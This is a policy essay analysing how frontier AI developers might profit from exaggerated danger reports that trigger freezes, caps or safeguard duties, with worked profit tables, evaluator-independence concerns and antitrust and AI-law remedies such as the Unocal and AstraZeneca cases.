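METR's own account of how it works is better evidence than this chain of donors. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It let companies drop out without public notice and contested relatively few redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and of little relevance to its main assessment. These may have been reasonable compromises, but they show that dependence on access can influence an evaluator even if it refuses companies' money.

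A formal standard might not remove that influence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published minimum conditions for independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains that these conditions miss pending job offers and recent employment, and cannot deal with an evaluator's wish to be invited back. He also reads them as requiring disclosure when a competitor owns part of an evaluator, but not expressly forbidding a competitor from controlling it. If so, a rival could influence the body that decides whether a freeze goes ahead.

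Shared beliefs might bias an evaluator as much as money does. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. An evaluator whose staff fear a catastrophe might be too ready to confirm a warning from a developer whose staff share that fear. The evaluator's errors would then not be independent of the developer's, even if both were honest.

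METR's record doesn't settle whether it has this bias. In its best-known disagreements with Anthropic, it thought the company had understated dangers. But it has also reached reassuring conclusions, for example about early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. A regulator could reduce the risk by asking two bodies with different funders and outlooks to test the same model. METR and the UK institute would be an imperfect pair, since the institute is one of METR's funders and partners.

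Finding more evaluators will be difficult. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite raising about $71m in commitments in six months. Its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Many of the people who can test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, so a regulator that excluded all former employees would have few competent testers.

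### Confirmation in a second developer's model

A regulator could wait to restrict the industry until an independent tester found the same ability in a second developer's model. Waiting would test the main reason for restricting everyone, that similar models are probably dangerous too. It would also remove the leader's gain in the 24-month example, because the rival reaches the leader's level after four months and the freeze would begin just as the leader's most profitable period ended.

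The drawback is that the rule would not respond to a dangerous capability while only one developer's model had it. The leader is likely to find new dangers first, and the regulator would have to let the leader's rivals keep working until one of them reached the same point. The wait might be short, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within weeks, but it would last a year if the leader were a year ahead.

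Rivals could also distort the second test. A rival that expected to lose from a freeze would have a reason to make its model look weak, which is easier than making it look strong. Two leading companies might also confirm each other's findings to hold back a third. So the same independent body would have to test both models, with enough access to notice if either company was hiding something. Even then, a negative result might only mean that the two models have different strengths.

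### Employees who speak up

Whistleblowers could expose dishonesty that no test of the model would reveal, such as a decision to delay reporting a sound result until a rival was about to launch. They are less likely to expose exaggeration, since an employee who thinks a warning is overcautious has only an opinion to report.

Employees may also be reluctant to object to an exaggerated warning. Those who own shares in the company would benefit if a freeze protected its lead, and those who fear AI may think too much alarm is better than too little. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, complained that the industry was "gambling with our lives". His case suggests that employees may come forward when they think their industry is being reckless, but it is little evidence of whether they would do so if their employer overstated a danger.

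Outside evaluators can look for such evidence by questioning staff. METR held about fifteen interviews for its study of Anthropic's research, and in October it proposed that developers allow private interviews as a general practice. Employees would probably speak more freely if their employer did not have to approve what the evaluator published. OpenAI in effect has this power over what Apollo publishes when it is Apollo's only source. Interviewers would also need to know whom to ask, because only a few executives may know why a company chose a particular announcement date.

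## What can a report set off without rewarding the developer that files it?

A developer has less reason to exaggerate a report if it gains little from filing it. The gain depends on what the report triggers, and the earlier 24-month example gives a figure for each kind of response. In that example, the leader earns $3bn a month until a rival matches its new model and $1bn a month afterwards. Its nearest rival needs four months to catch up.

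### The example under each restriction

Each restriction in the table takes effect immediately, and the freezes, the cap and the pause last six months. If the leader has to take its new model off sale, it earns $1bn a month from older products, but nothing while the rival is the only company selling at the new level. The safeguard duty requires protections that the leader already has and the rival needs two more months to build.

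The fourth column assumes that the leader also has a successor worth $4bn a month due in the final six months. The leader would then earn $50bn without a report, and the freezes, the cap and the pause would all delay the successor past the end of the period.

| Restriction | Leader's profit | Gain from reporting | Gain if a successor is due | Rival's profit at the new level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
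| No report | 4 × $3bn + 20 × $1bn = $32bn | – | – | $20bn |
| Freeze | 10 × $3bn + 14 × $1bn = $44bn | +$12bn | −$6bn | $14bn |
| Cap at the leader's level | 4 × $3bn + 20 × $1bn = $32bn | 0 | −$18bn | $20bn |
| Freeze, with the reported model off sale | 6 × $1bn + 4 × $3bn + 14 × $1bn = $32bn | 0 | −$18bn | $14bn |
| Safeguard duty | 6 × $3bn + 18 × $1bn = $36bn | +$4bn | +$4bn | $18bn |
| Waiting period, which applies with or without a report | 4 × $3bn + 20 × $1bn = $32bn | 0 | 0 | $20bn |
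| Pause on the reporter alone | 4 × $1bn + 2 × $0 + 18 × $1bn = $22bn | −$10bn | −$28bn | $24bn |

These results depend most on the leader's own plans. The safeguard duty is the only restriction that benefits the leader whether or not a successor is due, because it delays the rival without stopping the leader from selling or building anything.

The leader's profit also depends on what its older products earn while the new model is off sale. Each extra $1bn a month from them adds $6bn to that profit, so a freeze that takes the new model off sale breaks even only if they bring in $1bn a month. The pause on the reporter alone is so costly partly because all its customers leave when the rival's model arrives. If the reporter kept its $1bn a month during those two months, it would lose $8bn instead of $10bn.

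### Freezes, caps and the companies behind

The best argument for a freeze is that it keeps the rival from building a second model with the same dangerous ability. But a freeze also stops work that might have been harmless. Since the rival loses $6bn in the example, it has a strong reason to look for mistakes in the leader's evidence, so a regulator could invite the rival to comment on that evidence.

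A freeze does not have to depend on a report. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a proposal for the United States and China to pause frontier research together for a couple of years. The proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. No developer could trigger such a pause by announcing a test result. But in the example, the leading developer would earn $72bn if it could keep selling its model through a 24-month pause, so it might lobby hard for one.

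In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer a milder response. If automated AI research crossed a threshold for severe risk, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing AI. If the rival moved a quarter of its effort, its remaining four months of work would take about five months and ten days, and the leader would gain about $2.7bn instead of $12bn. Fist and colleagues also want any rule to avoid disadvantaging cautious labs or concentrating power in a few companies.

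Capping capabilities at the leader's current level doesn't reward the leader for reporting, because its rival can still reach that level on schedule. But two companies will soon have a model with the dangerous ability, which gives thieves two targets. The cap can prevent more dangerous models, but it does not contain the ability that prompted the report.

A cap also gives companies behind the leader a reason to trigger it. Suppose the leader is preparing a successor to its model, and a rival would earn nothing at the new level once that successor was on sale. A six-month cap that postpones the successor raises the rival's earnings from $14bn to $20bn, while the leader loses $18bn. The rival could test the leader's public model with its own tools and send the regulator the most alarming results. Those results might be accurate, and a rival has good reason to look for dangers the leader has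 missed or kept quiet about. But the regulator would need to treat them with the same suspicion as a leader's request for a freeze.

If the rule set the cap at the level of the reported model, a developer in third place could report its own model and leave the leader above the limit. The leader might then have to withdraw a product, or at least stop advancing while everyone else caught up. Setting the cap at the level of the most capable existing model would avoid this, although a company that was behind would still gain from stopping the leader there.

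A cap could instead rise on a timetable. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of a collective agreement, backed by a new international organisation, to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. The limit would apply even if nobody reported a danger. Companies would presumably argue about the rate instead, with those that are behind wanting a lower one.

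### Restricting only the reported model

Pausing only the developer that files the report removes its reason to exaggerate, but it also punishes honest reporting. The leader in the example loses $10bn by reporting, and the rival gains $4bn. If outsiders had a one-in-four chance of discovering that the leader had withheld a report, the penalty would have to exceed $40bn to make reporting worthwhile.

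Frontier developers already describe this pressure. In their July letter, employees wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework under which it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*).

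Much of the $10bn loss comes from treating the two companies differently. Suppose the regulator tests every frontier model when it is finished, and takes any model with the dangerous ability off sale for six months. The leader's model is off sale until the end of month six. The rival finishes its model at the end of month four, fails the same test and has to wait until the end of month ten. The leader therefore still has four months alone at the new level, and earns

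6 × $1bn + 4 × $3bn + 14 × $1bn = $32bn

This is what the leader would have earned with no restriction on anyone. The result depends on the regulator testing both models promptly and with equal rigour. If the regulator tested only the leader's model, the leader would earn $22bn, the same as when the pause covers only the reporter. If it tested only the rival's model, the leader would earn $44bn, the same as under a freeze.

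*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a full system of this kind, modelled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A company would need permission before training a model with more than some large amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal deployment, and the company would plan an experiment to meet each one. It could deploy the model only after passing them.

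If one company failed a test, that would not stop another, and no company could avoid a test by keeping quiet. The first difficulty *Certified Safe* lists is that a developer might use a model without permission, for example inside the company. It may also be hard to design a good experiment for each requirement, and the computing threshold may cover harmless models. Every developer, including those whose models turned out to be safe, would bear the system's delay and expense.

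A regulator could also combine an industry-wide freeze with a ban on selling the reported model, as Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme largely would. It could then adjust the leader's gain by allowing limited sales. If the leader's older products earned nothing, but vetted customers brought in a third of the new model's usual profit, the leader would again earn $1bn a month and break even. But the regulator would have to take these figures from the leader's forecasts, and a leader that wanted a freeze could understate its expected profit from limited sales.

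Developers outside the country complicate this. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the American developers closely. They learn from American companies' published research and proven techniques, and train their own models on the outputs of American models (distillation).

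Suppose a Chinese developer is seven months behind the leader, and the leader's new model is kept off the market for the first six. If the Chinese developer is not slowed, the leader has only one month of sales before it catches up and earns $26bn, which is $6bn less than if the leader had kept quiet. If the Chinese developer falls six months further behind because it has no new model to learn from, the leader earns $32bn, the same as if it had kept quiet. ChinaTalk suggests, with several caveats, that a six-month delay in releases might deprive Chinese developers of roughly six months of models to learn from.

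### Safeguard duties and OpenAI's proposal

A safeguard duty is attractive for safety because it produces safeguards as well as delay. The leader gains $2bn for each month the rival needs to comply, so a leader that helps write the standard has a reason to base it on the safeguards it already uses. A company with patented safeguards could profit as the inhaler manufacturers did.

OpenAI proposed standards of this sort on 30 November 2026 in a blog post by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes the post's two principles. The first is a cap on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human intelligence. The cap could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is a safeguard duty, which would require developers to demonstrate adequate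 safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

At the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor a model. OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and said that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". Shared standards would reduce that disadvantage for a cautious company.

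Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes two further conditions from the post: the standards must "accommodate different technical approaches", and interpreting them will require some judgement. The first would help prevent a standard built around one company's technology. The second would let a leading company argue that a rival's different method isn't good enough.

OpenAI could have a head start if a law required safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI already writes them before large reinforcement-learning runs that it expects to make a model meaningfully more capable. It would therefore have experienced staff and documents to reuse, while a competitor might need weeks to produce its first. A regulator could still require safety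 cases and reduce this advantage by publishing the requirement well before it took effect.

Another remedy is to give rivals access to the safeguards. If the leader had to supply them at a reasonable price, and the rival could install them in two weeks instead of building its own in two months, the leader's gain would fall from $4bn to $1bn. Some safeguards would be hard to transfer because they depend on the details of one company's models, and sharing others widely might help attackers get around them. Forced sharing might also make developers less willing to invest in safeguards. An independent body should probably handle the exchange, so that companies don't learn their rivals' launch dates from it, as Reckitt did.

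### A threshold without a claim of danger

OpenAI would base its thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and it promised to publish its own progress. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to each successive piece of a text. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives each correct piece a one-in-ten chance scores 10.

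Such a threshold could apply without a developer claiming that its model was dangerous. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies calculate the measure differently, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

A model's perplexity depends partly on how it divides text into pieces. Suppose two models give the same passage an overall probability of one in ten billion. If one divides the passage into ten pieces, its perplexity is 10. If the other divides it into 20, its perplexity is about 3.2, although it predicted the passage no better. A regulator could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of pieces, and could use texts that developers had never seen. Even a fair measure would reveal little about a model's skill at a particular dangerous task, such as breaking into networks, which is why OpenAI wants to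 use other evaluations alongside it.

Enforcement is the larger gap. UA.News notes that OpenAI doesn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman write that the laboratories alone should not decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence. But if companies agreed on the standards among themselves, rivals might judge one another's safeguards, with the same incentives as in the example.

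### Amodei's five principles

A few hours before OpenAI's post, Amodei had outlined a law in his second essay on pacing. It would cover only frontier companies, and unlike OpenAI, he wanted the government to enforce it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his five principles in enough detail to compare them with OpenAI's two.

| Provision | What makes it apply | Whom it restricts |
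|---|---|---|
| Amodei: risk assessments | A developer starts training a new frontier model or using it internally | Nobody |
| Amodei: mandatory tests, with a power to block models | A government agency or licensed tester finds an unacceptable risk | The developer of that model |
| Amodei: embedded evaluators | A company develops frontier models | Nobody |
| Amodei: waiting period of 60 to 90 days | A developer has a much more capable model | That developer |
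| Amodei: pacing | A model passes a capability threshold without matching safety improvements | The developer of that model |
| OpenAI: evolving limits | AI reaches the current limit relative to people | Every developer at the limit |
| OpenAI: safeguards at each threshold | A developer wants to go past a threshold | That developer |

None of these provisions would let one developer's threshold report automatically stop another developer's work. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as release, but they would apply this power to a particular model after testing it. If they tested every company's models equally well, the leader would earn close to the $32bn it would earn without any restriction.

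A report could still matter wherever officials have discretion. Under Amodei's plan, a qualified agency would set the capability thresholds, for which he proposes no figures, and could extend the waiting period. A leader with alarming test results might persuade the agency to lengthen the wait for everyone, and if that delayed the rival by a month, the leader would gain $2bn. The agency could reduce this risk by requiring independent evidence before changing a rule that applied to several companies. States could also go further than the federal law, so one of them could in principle require an industry-wide freeze when a developer files a report.

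Developers might under-report risks in the required assessments. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He cites Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps a separate policy of its own. Independent audits would help, but he asks who would carry them out and who would decide whether an assessment was good enough.

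### How a waiting period works

Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. During the wait, a developer could use its new model for safety work but not to advance its next frontier models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says he thinks even a limited delay, such as Anthropic's own 14 days, would be enough to stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

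annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how a mandatory wait could begin without any report of danger. During training, a developer regularly saves versions of its model, called checkpoints. It would send an auditor a hash of each one, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact contents. The developer could use a checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after filing its hash. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90.

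The auditor could later check that the model in use matched the one on file. Training could continue in the meantime. annawang rejects a ban on training the next checkpoint, partly because it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

A model family would come under the rule once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Developers would therefore be tempted to claim that a model was only a small improvement, and annawang suggests penalizing those that wrongly claim an exemption. In an emergency, the auditor, but not the developer, could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the decision.

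A wait of this kind gives the leader little to exploit. When the leader finishes a better model, it has to continue its research with an older one, while the rival keeps using its best existing model. The rival faces the same wait when its own new model is ready. A well-staffed developer could shorten the delay by filing checkpoints early and often, but it wouldn't need to report any danger to do so.

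The main objection is that the wait might not slow AI development much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's model of how quickly AI could speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Researchers in the model kept using the best system already in use, which was only slightly behind the newest one. Amodei had hoped pacing would give "an extra year or two", so a 60-day wait would provide about a third of his lower figure.

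These estimates come from a single forecasting model and could be badly wrong in either direction. But they illustrate how a restriction mild enough to leave competition almost unchanged may also add little time for safety work. A longer wait could add more, and annawang mentions an AI Futures Project idea that would let developers do AI research only with systems trained at least nine months earlier.

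### Expiry dates and exit conditions

An industry-wide freeze benefits the leader more with each month it lasts, so it should expire early. Extending it should require new evidence from an independent tester, not just a request from the developer that filed the report.

A short deadline can be dangerous if the test takes longer than expected. *Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 US law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. An AI regulator might also need more time for an unusually difficult test, but it could limit the longer restriction to the models still under suspicion.

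Under the 2023 pausing scheme, the reporting developer could partly control when everyone else resumed by investigating slowly. A better rule would let each rival leave the freeze by showing that its own model lacked the dangerous ability or had adequate protections. If the rival could do that in one month, the reporting developer would gain $2bn however long its own investigation took.

The regulator would also have to write the exit conditions before it knew who would meet them first. If the leader already had the required safeguards, it could leave the freeze at once while its rivals stayed in, and the freeze would in effect be a safeguard requirement that favoured the leader. The regulator could keep every company in the freeze until several had complied, but that would keep well-protected models out of use and let the slowest company delay the rest. Giving rivals access to the safeguards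 would be less wasteful.

### Over-reporting against under-reporting

A rule that takes away a dishonest developer's gain can also make an honest developer lose money. Suppose the regulator charged every leader $12bn for triggering a six-month freeze. A leader with no successor on the way would break even. A leader with a successor on the way would lose $18bn, $6bn from the freeze and $12bn from the charge, so it would probably keep quiet about a real danger if it thought it could. The regulator cannot set the right charge for each company because it doesn't know their plans.

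It could make the payment depend on an independent test instead. In the previous section's arrangement, the test lasts a month, is wrong 10% of the time, and ends the freeze if it does not confirm the report. A dishonest leader with no successor gains $3bn on average. An honest leader with a successor loses $5.5bn on average, because it has a 90% chance of a six-month freeze, which costs it $6bn, and a 10% chance of a one-month freeze, which costs $1bn.

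To make both of them indifferent, the regulator would have to pay about $6.6bn for each confirmed report and charge about $4.1bn for each unconfirmed one. A government seems very unlikely to pay a company billions for having built something dangerous. Test errors would also force one in ten honest developers to pay the charge, and an honest leader with no successor would collect the payment on top of its gain from the freeze.

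Restrictions that apply whether or not anyone files a report avoid this problem more easily. If the regulator tests every new frontier model, or makes every developer wait before using one for research, filing a report doesn't change either requirement. Developers then have nothing to gain by exaggerating and less reason to keep quiet. But such rules work best for dangers the tests already cover. A developer's staff may discover an unexpected ability between scheduled tests, and the regulator would still want to hear about it quickly.

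The regulator could respond to such a report by bringing the tests forward for both the reporting developer and its rivals. If it thought the danger too urgent to wait, it could freeze the industry for a month while the tests ran, then restrict only the models that failed. The freeze would earn a leader with no successor $2bn, or about 6% of its $32bn profit, and cost a leader with a successor $1bn, or 2% of its $50bn profit.

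Both amounts are small enough that other considerations, such as a developer's reputation or fear of liability, might outweigh them. A regulator more worried about developers failing to report than about false alarms might even accept the $2bn gain as an incentive to report. But a leader could file another report as the month ended, so the rule would have to stop repeat reports of the same ability from starting a new freeze.

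## Does the law punish a misleading report to a regulator?

Even a one-month freeze can earn a leading developer $2bn. If the developer lied to obtain it, a rival in the United States would probably turn first to antitrust law, but that law largely exempts attempts to influence the government. California, New York and the EU forbid some false statements about AI risk, though their fines are small compared with what a leader could gain.

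### Petitioning against a competitor

In the *Noerr* case (1961), railroads had run a joint publicity campaign for laws that would damage the trucking business. Their public relations firm made its material look like the views of independent citizens and civic groups. The US Supreme Court considered this unethical but held that the campaign did not break antitrust law. It reasoned that elected governments need to hear what people want and that the Constitution protects the right to petition. In *Pennington* (1965), the coal-wage dispute that Williamson analysed, the Court extended the protection to lobbying of federal officials, even when the lobbying was intended to hurt competitors.

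The protection does not cover a "sham" petition, in which a company uses the government's process to hurt a competitor and does not care about the result. For example, one group of trucking firms opposed its competitors' licence applications regardless of their merits. *Professional Real Estate Investors* (1993) set a two-part test for sham lawsuits. First, the suit must be so baseless that no reasonable person could expect to win it. A court may ask whether the company was using the process itself to hurt a competitor only if the suit meets that standard.

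A leader that exaggerates a danger to obtain a six-month freeze wants the result, so its report would not be a sham in this sense. A leader that expected an independent test to contradict it, and wanted only the month-long freeze during the test, would come closer to a sham. But its rival would still have to prove that the report was baseless, which would be hard if the report claimed only that the developer could not rule out a danger.

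### Lying outside politics

The Supreme Court has suggested that companies have less freedom to lie to courts and agencies than to legislators, but it has never settled how far antitrust law can punish such lies. In a 2004 opinion, *In the Matter of Union Oil Company of California*, FTC Chairman Timothy Muris cited nine federal appeals courts that had indicated that a misrepresentation to government can lose its protection from antitrust law in some settings. A tenth, the Third Circuit, was sceptical.

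One of the cases he describes is close to an automatic trigger. Natural gas producers allegedly gave a Texas agency false forecasts of demand, which the agency put into a formula that set their competitors' production quotas. The agency had no practical way to check the figures. The court refused to protect the producers because, in its view, the agency had not really made the decision. In another case, AT&T told the federal telephone regulator that competitors' equipment could harm its network. The court called these claims "unsupportable" and held that AT&T had done more than argue its position.

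The Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in a dispute over a planned surgery centre. A hospital had opposed the centre by telling state officials that its own outpatient building was nearly finished, when builders had completed only the shell. The court protected the hospital from liability, partly because the officials knew the facts were disputed, investigated them and let everyone respond.

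### What Unocal told California

The FTC's opinion concerned Unocal, an oil company that owned refineries in California. In 1988 the state legislature told the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to reduce pollution from cars, partly by setting new standards for petrol. Unocal had studied how the composition of petrol affects emissions, and in December 1990 it applied for a patent based on the research.

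According to the FTC's complaint, CARB held a workshop in June 1991 on its proposed standards, which did not yet limit T50, the temperature at which half of a fuel has evaporated. Nine days later Unocal presented its research to CARB's staff to convince them that T50 was important. Unocal's managers had decided not to mention the pending patent, to which T50 was also central. In August the company wrote to CARB that it now considered the data "non-proprietary" and available to the public.

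CARB relied on Unocal's equations and in November adopted limits on eight properties of petrol, including T50. Unocal's patent claims covered five of the eight, and in March 1992 the company amended the claims to match the rules more closely. The US Patent Office granted the patent in February 1994, but Unocal did not announce it until January 1995. By then refiners had invested heavily in equipment to make the new petrol. Six of them challenged the patent in court and lost. A jury set a royalty of 5.75 cents a gallon, and the refiners paid Unocal $91m in damages, costs and legal fees.

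Unocal said publicly that it expected to earn up to $150m a year from licensing its petrol patents. The FTC later said that, without antitrust action, the patents could have added more than $500m a year to what Californians paid for petrol.

The FTC accused Unocal of hiding its financial interest in the rule that its emissions research supported, not of falsifying the research. Unocal replied that people in the oil industry used "proprietary" to mean confidential, so its letter had said only that the data were no longer secret. It also argued that CARB had shown no interest in patents.

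An administrative judge dismissed the case in November 2003. He reasoned that writing a rule for a whole industry is like passing a law, so antitrust law protected Unocal even if it had lied. In the *Brief of the States of California* (2004), CARB itself joined about twenty states in asking the FTC to revive the case. The commissioners revived it in July 2004 by a vote of 5–0. Muris wrote that false petitioning loses its protection only if it happens outside politics and the falsehood is deliberate, verifiable and central to the outcome. He also required that it be possible to prove and remedy the effect without undermining the agency that the company deceived.

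Muris decided whether a proceeding was political by asking whether officials expected the truth, how much discretion they had, how much they had to rely on the company for facts, and whether anyone could show that the falsehood caused the decision. He concluded that CARB's proceeding could be nonpolitical if the FTC proved its allegations.

The FTC's *Union Oil Company of California; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2005) presented a settlement for public comment in June 2005, while Chevron was buying Unocal. Unocal agreed to stop enforcing the patents, drop its pending lawsuits over them and release them to the public, but it paid no fine. The settlement came almost 14 years after the August letter, and no court decided whether Unocal had deliberately misled CARB.

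An AI developer could copy Unocal without exaggerating any danger. It could report a real capability, recommend a particular safeguard, and not mention that it had applied for a patent on that safeguard. A regulator could guard against this by requiring anyone who proposes a safeguard to disclose any patents or applications that cover it.

### Would a threshold report be a petition?

A developer that tells Congress or the public that AI has become dangerous is petitioning much as the railroads did, and US antitrust law would probably protect it even if it lied. A legally required threshold report would be more like the gas producers' forecasts. The developer would have to file it, and officials would expect it to be true and have little discretion over whether it triggered a restriction. The more automatic the trigger, the more easily a rival could argue that the developer had caused the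 restriction.

A regulator's own tests could weaken that argument. If an independent body investigated the claim, heard the rival's objections and wrongly confirmed the danger, the leader could compare its case to the hospital's. Testing is still worth doing because it stops many false reports from succeeding, but those that succeed despite it might be harder to punish.

If a developer said it could not rule out a danger, it would also be hard to show that this was false. Muris quotes a leading antitrust treatise, under which the falsehood must be "clear and apparent with respect to particular and sharply defined facts". A rival would have to prove how likely the developer privately thought the danger was.

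A precautionary trigger could make even a lie legally irrelevant. The Third Circuit has dealt with allegedly false facts by setting them aside and asking whether the petition still had a reasonable basis. Suppose a developer falsely reports that its model completed half of a set of network attacks, when it completed a fifth. If the trigger requires only that the danger cannot be ruled out, and a fifth is enough to meet that standard, the true figure would have led to the freeze anyway.

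Regulators could make such reports easier to check by requiring the facts behind the judgement. The report could state the developer's estimate of the chance that the model has the capability, the number of attempts, any hints staff gave, the harness, and the date staff first had the result. Leaving out a material fact could then count as deception, since Muris treats omissions as a form of misrepresentation. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, holding that an honest opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis.

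### AstraZeneca and the European rule

EU law makes it easier to punish a company for a misleading statement to a public authority if the company dominates its market. In the 1990s, AstraZeneca asked patent offices in several European countries for certificates that would protect Losec, its very successful ulcer drug, from generics for longer. Its rights depended on when the drug was first authorised for sale in the European Community. AstraZeneca gave the date as March 1988, although France had authorised Losec in April 1987. The later date made the drug eligible for certificates in Germany and Denmark and lengthened its protection elsewhere.

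AstraZeneca argued that the law was ambiguous and that it had reasonably counted from the date when a country had also settled the drug's price. In 2012 the EU Court of Justice held that the company should have told the patent offices it was using this interpretation. The Court also held that the misleading statements could be an abuse even in countries where officials had noticed the problem. After switching to tablets, the company had also withdrawn its authorisations for Losec capsules in three countries, which made it harder for generic makers to enter the market. The Court upheld a fine of €52.5m.

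The case suggests that a developer that openly explained a cautious assumption in a threshold report would have a good defence, while one that hid the assumption could be liable even without proof that it intended to deceive. In the Roche and Novartis case, the Court relied on a different rule, which covers agreements between companies and applies even if neither is dominant.

Proving dominance would be the main obstacle to using the AstraZeneca rule against an AI developer. A leader whose nearest rival is four months behind may not be dominant, however large its profits. Under American law, a rival that sues a single company must similarly show that the company had monopoly power or was dangerously close to getting it. The FTC has somewhat broader powers over unfair competition, but private companies can't use them. From 2027 a new California ban on monopolisation will give enforcers another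 basis for action, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

### The rules written for AI

California's SB 53 avoids many of these difficulties because it bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk whether or not they affect competition. The ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, and it includes statements about how a developer manages the risk. The law exempts good-faith statements only if they were also reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim could still break it.

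The ban's wording refers to the developer's own models, so a leading developer that described its own model accurately but falsely claimed that a rival's was just as dangerous might escape it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the penalties, which apply to large developers and are limited to $1m per violation. A rival that lost billions could complain to the attorney general but could not sue under the Act.

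New York's RAISE Act has a similar ban, with the fines of up to $1m and then $3m described earlier, and also leaves enforcement to the state. The EU's AI Act allows larger fines. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. This provision might not cover an alarming announcement that nobody had requested.

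Knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a US government agency is already a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. This would cover a developer that sent false test results to the Commerce Department, even if no AI law required it to send any.

### How large a fine would have to be

Suppose that in the 24-month example independent testers expose half of all false reports after one month, the regulator then lifts the freeze early, and nobody ever exposes the other half. A leader with no successor on the way gains $2bn if it is exposed and $12bn if it is not, or $7bn on average. Since it would pay a fine only half the time, the fine would have to exceed $14bn to deter it. In general,

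smallest deterrent fine = average gain from a false report ÷ chance of paying the fine

| Chance of exposure after one month | Leader's average gain before any fine | Fine needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $9.5bn | $38bn |
| 50% | $7bn | $14bn |
| 75% | $4.5bn | $6bn |
| 100% | $2bn | $2bn |

The leader would earn back California's maximum fine of $1m in about 22 minutes of the freeze, and New York's $3m in a little over an hour. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of $60bn a year, the largest fine would be $1.8bn under the EU's AI Act and $6bn, or 10% of turnover, under EU competition law. The $6bn fine would be enough to deter false reports only if testers exposed at least three-quarters of them.

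Lawsuits by rivals would cost the leader less than one might expect, at most $1.5bn on average. American antitrust law lets a successful plaintiff recover three times its losses. If the regulator lifts the freeze after a month, the rival has lost $1bn and could recover $3bn, but the regulator does so only half the time.

Slow enforcement makes deterrence much harder. If the misleading report were exposed six years after the freeze, about as late as the first large Suboxone settlement, the leader would have its full $12bn whether or not it was caught. With a 50% chance of exposure, the fine would need to be worth $24bn at the time of the report. At a discount rate of 1% a month, that is equivalent to a fine of about $49bn six years later.

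### Knowing falsehood and mistaken caution

A $14bn fine would frighten honest developers too if the regulator could impose it whenever a second test failed to confirm a report. In the earlier example, the second test wrongly rejects 10% of true reports, so an honest developer would face an average penalty of $1.4bn for reporting a real danger and might prefer to say nothing. A regulator should therefore fine developers for lying about their evidence or deliberately hiding it, but not for drawing too cautious a conclusion from evidence they fully disclosed.

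This protects honest developers, but it also makes dishonest ones harder to punish. A failed replication may show that a claim was wrong without showing that anyone knew it was. If investigators could prove knowledge in only a fifth of the exposed cases, the leader would pay in 10% of all cases, and the fine would have to exceed $70bn. A fine that large could destroy the company, and a court would probably be reluctant to impose it.

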